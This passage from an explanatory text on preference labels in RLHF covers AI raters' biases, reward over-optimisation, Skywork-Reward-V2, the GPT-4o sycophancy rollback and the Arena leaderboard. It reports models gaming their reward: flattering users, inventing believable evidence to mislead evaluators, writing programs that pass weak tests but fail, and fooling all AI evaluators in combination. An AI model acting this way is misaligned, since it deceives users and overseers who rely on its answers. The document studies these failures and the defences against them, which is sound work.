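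| Deciding whether an answer shows a given undesirable behaviour | 86.7% agreement, kappa 0.71 | 88.9% agreement, kappa 0.76 |
| Classifying what a chatbot does with its claim when a user disagrees | Kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.54 |

The first row comes from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), which compares GPT-4.1 with two graduate students on 100 answers. The second comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which six people judged 90 answers between them.

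The third, from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), shows that different errors can produce similar kappas. On items where both people chose the same one of four categories, the AI rater matched them only 44.9% of the time. It matched them 85.2% of the time when the researchers reduced the choice to whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim. The AI rater evidently drew the finer distinctions differently from both people.

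Newer models can also be consistently too strict. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Kimi K3 on average rated the fluency of texts 0.50 points lower than human annotators did, and a DeepSeek model rated it 0.72 points lower. The difference varied by language, so adding a fixed amount to every score would not correct it.

These tests used single answers and detailed rules. AI raters did worse on preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Judged against carefully verified labels, language models alone were right on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without AI tools were right on 81% and 76%.

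### Testing AI raters for bias

An AI rater may favour whichever answer comes first. A developer can detect this bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the rater picks the same position both times. Lee and colleagues found the bias in their raters, especially the smaller ones, so they averaged the probabilities from the two orders.

Suppose a rater would give answer A a probability of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) without this bias, and the bias multiplies the odds of whichever answer comes first by four. A then gets 86% when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 56%, so A still wins, but by less than it should. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 60%, provided the bias is equally strong in both orders. If the rater gives only a choice and picks whichever answer comes first both times, the pair is a tie, and the developer has paid for two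 labels that don't show which answer is better.

A cheaper method is to randomise the order of the answers, which turns a consistent bias into random label flips that training can average out. Telling the rater to ignore the order is less reliable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models a prompt warning against this bias, and all nine still leaned towards the first answer.

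Judging each pair in both orders does not correct a bias towards longer answers, because swapping the answers does not change their lengths. To test for this bias, a developer needs some pairs in which the longer answer is better and others in which it is worse. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, uses a similar approach for style. Its hard pairs combine a correct answer with a wrong one written in a better style, while the two answers in its normal pairs have the same style.

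Liu and colleagues report that one of their earlier reward models was right on 71.9% of normal pairs but only 42.1% of hard ones. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so style was misleading the model. Their best new model trained on the curated data scored 95.0% on normal pairs and 86.5% on hard ones. Better training data can evidently remove much, but not all, of a style bias.

Developers can also adjust for length when they compare finished models. Lee and colleagues' models wrote longer answers after training on either kind of feedback, and still beat the baseline after this adjustment. On another dataset, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the adjustment. Adjusting for length makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't change the training labels. It can also overcorrect, since some longer answers are better because they contain more.

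An AI rater may also favour text from its own model family, which is harder to measure because that family's answers may be better. Testing for this bias requires people and AI raters from several companies to judge the same answers. Suppose people prefer company X's answers to a rival's 50% of the time, other companies' raters do so 51% of the time, and X's own rater does so 60% of the time. Most of the ten-point difference between X's rater and people would then be bias towards X. *EUDAIMONIA* includes part of this test, rescoring every model's answers with raters from two other companies and checking those raters against the same six people.

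Using a rater from another company removes only some of the shared errors. On a sentence-pair task, Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of models from the same company, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

### Why more votes add little

A model asked the same question many times mostly repeats its errors. Liu and colleagues list results for J1-Llama-70B, a model trained as a rater, on preference pairs from real users. It was right 66.3% of the time with one answer and 67.0% with a vote over 32 answers. If its errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that averaging several rounds of written reasoning from one model made its labels agree less with people's.

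Different models are better, but not by much. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation r, the formula for shared errors implies that they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven companies label 1,000 sentence pairs, each of which already had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

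On 1,000 preference pairs with fixed correct answers, the nine models' votes were worth only two independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model, though a developer needs gold labels to know which model is best. Dawid and Skene's method did no better than the majority on these pairs and slightly worse on the sentence pairs, as expected when annotators share a bias.

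Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the sentence tasks. That comparison favours people, because their own majority vote defined the correct answers and some of the pairs were ambiguous. The preference pairs are better evidence of shared mistakes, since their correct answers did not depend on a vote.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel of 32 models, which was still equivalent to only about two votes by the same measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding those replacements also requires items that people have labelled.

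### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI combined AI raters with a small amount of human checking. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained requests or answers written by models, and AI had also supplied many of the labels. The researchers used iterative relabelling to decide which labels to trust.

The first stage covered roughly a million pairs in eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

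1. People verified a small set of pairs. They had notes from language models on what a good answer should contain, and could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
3. A program searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.
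4. Several language models labelled the pairs it found, after seeing up to eight similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers combined their votes.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 depended on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the verified answer. If p was 50% or less, the program retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. New labels therefore went mainly to the kinds of comparison for which p was low.

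The second stage processed the remaining pairs, about 39 million, without human annotators. An existing label stayed if the best reward model gave it a probability above 50%; otherwise, the AI raters decided. The researchers also trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs alone. They then kept a pair only if this model and either the AI raters or the first reward model agreed with its label. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

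Fewer than 20 annotators produced the human labels over about nine months. Together they labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or at most 0.3% of the collection.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The amount of data alone does not explain the gain. In an experiment with an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set hardly improved the reward model. After curation, about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of that collection, were enough to train a model that beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

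The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, in the first round only. Filtering new pairs with AI raters alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI raters similar human-verified pairs improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points. The benefit of human checking depended heavily on how people worked:

| How people checked the new pairs | Reward model's average score |
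|---|---|
| No new pairs added | 71.0 |
| Read the conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| Also read the AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and the choice of set alone changed scores by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be due to chance. The large gain came from people who could look things up, run code and consult AI. Their work was very different from cheap crowd labelling, and the gain is not evidence for human judgement without AI.

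With human guidance and similar examples, the AI raters matched 93% of the verified labels on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones. But the examples came from the same verified collection as the test pairs, so the raters may have matched partly by copying the annotators' standards. The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide on. The benchmarks mostly have clear answers too, so they would not show whether the reward model does badly on pairs people disagree about.

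Many of the labels on the 14 million rejected pairs were probably wrong, since adding rejected pairs with their labels flipped raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. But Liu and colleagues did not verify the flipped pairs thoroughly, and some of the original labels may have recorded real minority preferences.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fully automatic curation was unsatisfactory. They could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at full scale, so their conclusion may no longer hold for models from late 2026.

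### Models that label data for their successors

Human ratings can also be used to build automatic raters. In 2025, Deccan Herald relayed a Wired report that more than 200 contract workers who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Gemini through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic had lost their jobs. According to Wired, internal documents showed that GlobalLogic was developing AI tools to rate chatbot answers, and the workers feared they were helping to train their replacements. One was told only that the project was ramping down, so the report doesn't establish that automatic raters caused the dismissals.

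An automatic rater can then train a new model, which can label data for the next one. A single round can improve the new model even when the rater is no better than the model it trains. Lee and colleagues trained a model using scores from 1 to 10 that a fixed copy of its starting version gave to its answers. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time. Like people, the model may have been better at judging answers than at writing them.

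Repeated relabelling can make errors permanent. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs the wrong answer sounds more confident, and the AI raters choose it 60% of the time. On the other pairs, they make random errors 10% of the time, so 20% of all the labels are wrong. A reward model that learns the majority pattern perfectly will choose the wrong answer in every pair where it sounds more confident, and the correct answer in all the others. If the model relabels the data, 20% of the labels are still wrong, but now every error favours the more confident answer. Another round of training and relabelling changes nothing, because the model already agrees with every label.

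When networks corrected their own image labels, their errors clustered in much the same way. The second stage of Skywork's method has a similar weakness, because it can keep a wrong label without review if the reward model has learned the same mistake. The reward model trained only on human-verified pairs provides some protection, but only against mistakes the annotators recognised, and only on pairs similar to those they checked.

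The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers went on to use AI raters to evaluate models as well as to train them. If the same rater does both jobs, a model that has learned the rater's mistakes will get a higher score for them.

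## Models and developers that exploit errors in preference labels

A wrong label in an ordinary training set leads a classifier to make mistakes on similar items. Errors in preference labels can do more damage, because developers train an assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours both. Developers face the same problem when they pick the highest-scoring of several finished models.

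### Why high scores contain more error

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent, follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount. Over all answers, the errors cancel out. Among the top-scoring answers they don't, because a lucky error helped to put those answers at the top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this:

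expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error),

where V is the variance. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is error. An answer that scores 4 points above average is really only about 2 points better than average.

Errors like these make selection less effective, but choosing from more answers still gives a better one. Rare, large errors can reverse this, so that choosing from more answers gives a worse one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is three standard deviations worse than average, but the reward model gives it the highest score. The table shows the average true quality of the top-scoring answer, in standard deviations above the mean.

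| Answers to choose from | Quality with random errors only | Chance that a terrible answer wins | Quality with both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | −3.00 |

The fault affects only 0.1% of answers, so a test on ordinary pairs would hardly reveal it, but heavy selection turns up an affected answer almost every time.

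### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

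With both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, which is known as over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted

true quality = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

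Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no more than stopping training early would, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

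The large reward model defined the truth in this experiment, so no label was wrong, and all the over-optimisation came from what the smaller models had failed to learn. Gao and colleagues point out that mismatches between people's labels and what they want would be another source of it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. Adjusting for length during training did not remove it and may have made it worse.

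Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far more comparisons can help. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the assistant may move from the original model (the square of Gao and colleagues' d). Once the comparisons are the bottleneck, going from 3,000 to 300,000 of them raises the achievable improvement by only about 25%. A developer should therefore let the assistant move further only as fast as the logarithm of M grows.

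The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, including those from tests with noisy labels. But the label errors were random and became rarer as the difference in quality grew, so the result doesn't cover biases that annotators share.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

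OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model complimented users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

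The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

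A small change in weights can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and the flattering answer scores 1 point higher on thumbs-up data. If the thumbs-up data has 30% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.05 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.10 points higher, and training pushes all similar answers towards flattery.

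OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, including thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers. It was therefore unlikely to reveal a bias in that reward, just as a test set cannot reveal mistakes that the same annotators also made in the training set. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

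OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also said it planned to offer users an optional early trial and to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

These accounts are unusually frank, but they don't include measurements of sycophancy before or after the update, or the weight of the thumbs-up reward. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the problem came from users' ratings and how much from the other changes.

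Other preference data has a similar bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and others that people judging Anthropic's comparisons were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 test by Chen and others in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Both results predate the models of 2026, so they don't show whether those models flatter users less.

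### Answers that convince people without being right

Users can notice flattery more easily than a convincing wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on public votes on chatbot answers. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork then had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests,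 so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from rated arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
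| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, yet people approved of them more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on each answer as before, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more believable evidence for its answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

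Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score only how good the argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. The code also cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the language model could not have worked out the answer. The language model could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

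Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with public votes as the reward, but with the full story, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers have to shorten long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real annotators don't have time to check long sources. The need to shorten texts is a weak defence of training a model on questions it cannot answer. The point about annotators is better, since a hurried annotator who judges an answer without reading its sources is much like that reward model. The experiment is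 good evidence that training with a reward model that cannot check facts can produce a model that misleads people, but it is little evidence of how often this happens when both models have the information they need.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results from a newer experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test about marketplace products, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

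### Choosing the best of many models by public vote

Developers can also exploit errors in preference labels without any training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, and AI companies use its leaderboard to advertise their models.

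Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best version's score. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

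They secretly entered the same model twice to show that luck affects scores. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 is therefore unremarkable, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

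Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objects in *Our response* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It calculates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter several versions.

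Arena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but they don't remove a real advantage in pleasing voters. Arena's operators see pleasing voters as the purpose of the test, and The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That depends on why voters prefer an answer. If they favour confident or flattering answers, a company that picks the winner from 27 versions is selecting for those habits, and the version it picks will still score well as more votes come in.

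Companies can also train on the requests and votes they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to Arena's public votes.

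Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Companies that offer a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and general-release versions are identical. Arena also publishes a list of models it has retired from voting. But it still lets companies test several versions and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be permanent and public, with a limit of perhaps three versions at a time.

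All of this concerns voters who give honest opinions, but malicious annotators can also corrupt preference data deliberately.

### Fresh labels on the new model's answers

As training changes an assistant, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Developers can respond by relabelling during training. They collect new comparisons of the current assistant's answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the assistant. If the reward model has started to overrate very long answers, annotators will see such answers and can reject them.

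Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds, with new labels for each, true quality rises by

βd log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so the first few rounds add the most. The extra labels don't reduce the loss from independent random errors, which is part of α.

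*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation, treating a reward model's scores as the true preferences. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable method, although it left less room for optimisation.

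In these simulations, the new labels were always correct. New labels from people help only if those people recognise the fault. ChatGPT's users constantly supplied new ratings, and OpenAI thinks those ratings made the flattery worse.

### Several reward models

An answer that exploits one reward model's mistake may not score highly on another, so developers can train several and combine their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this reduced over-optimisation. Combining scores worked better when the reward models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. But some faults remained because all the reward models made similar errors.

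The formula for shared errors shows how much developers can expect to gain by averaging the scores of several reward models. With one model whose errors vary as much as true quality, half of a high score's excess over the mean is error. Averaging five such models lowers that share to 17% if their errors are independent, but only to 38% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot lower the share below 33%.

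AI raters have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with scores from several AI evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined score kept rising. The model had learned to answer in ways that fooled all the evaluators.

### Checks against facts

When an answer can be checked, developers can reward correctness instead of someone's opinion of the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way, using the answer key for the stories and the full set of tests for the programs. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained on imitations of human judgement.

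Even a check against facts has to be thorough, because a model will learn to exploit whatever the check leaves out. When each program was checked with two simple tests, the model learned to write programs that passed them but didn't work. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem.

Many requests, such as one for a polite email to a landlord, have no single correct answer, but developers can still test responses for particular qualities. To detect sycophancy, they could ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong belief, and count how often the model changes a correct answer to agree with the user. This check needs only questions with known answers, so it doesn't depend on whether annotators like being flattered. It would miss flattery on matters of opinion, such as praise for a bad poem, where developers still need careful human judges.
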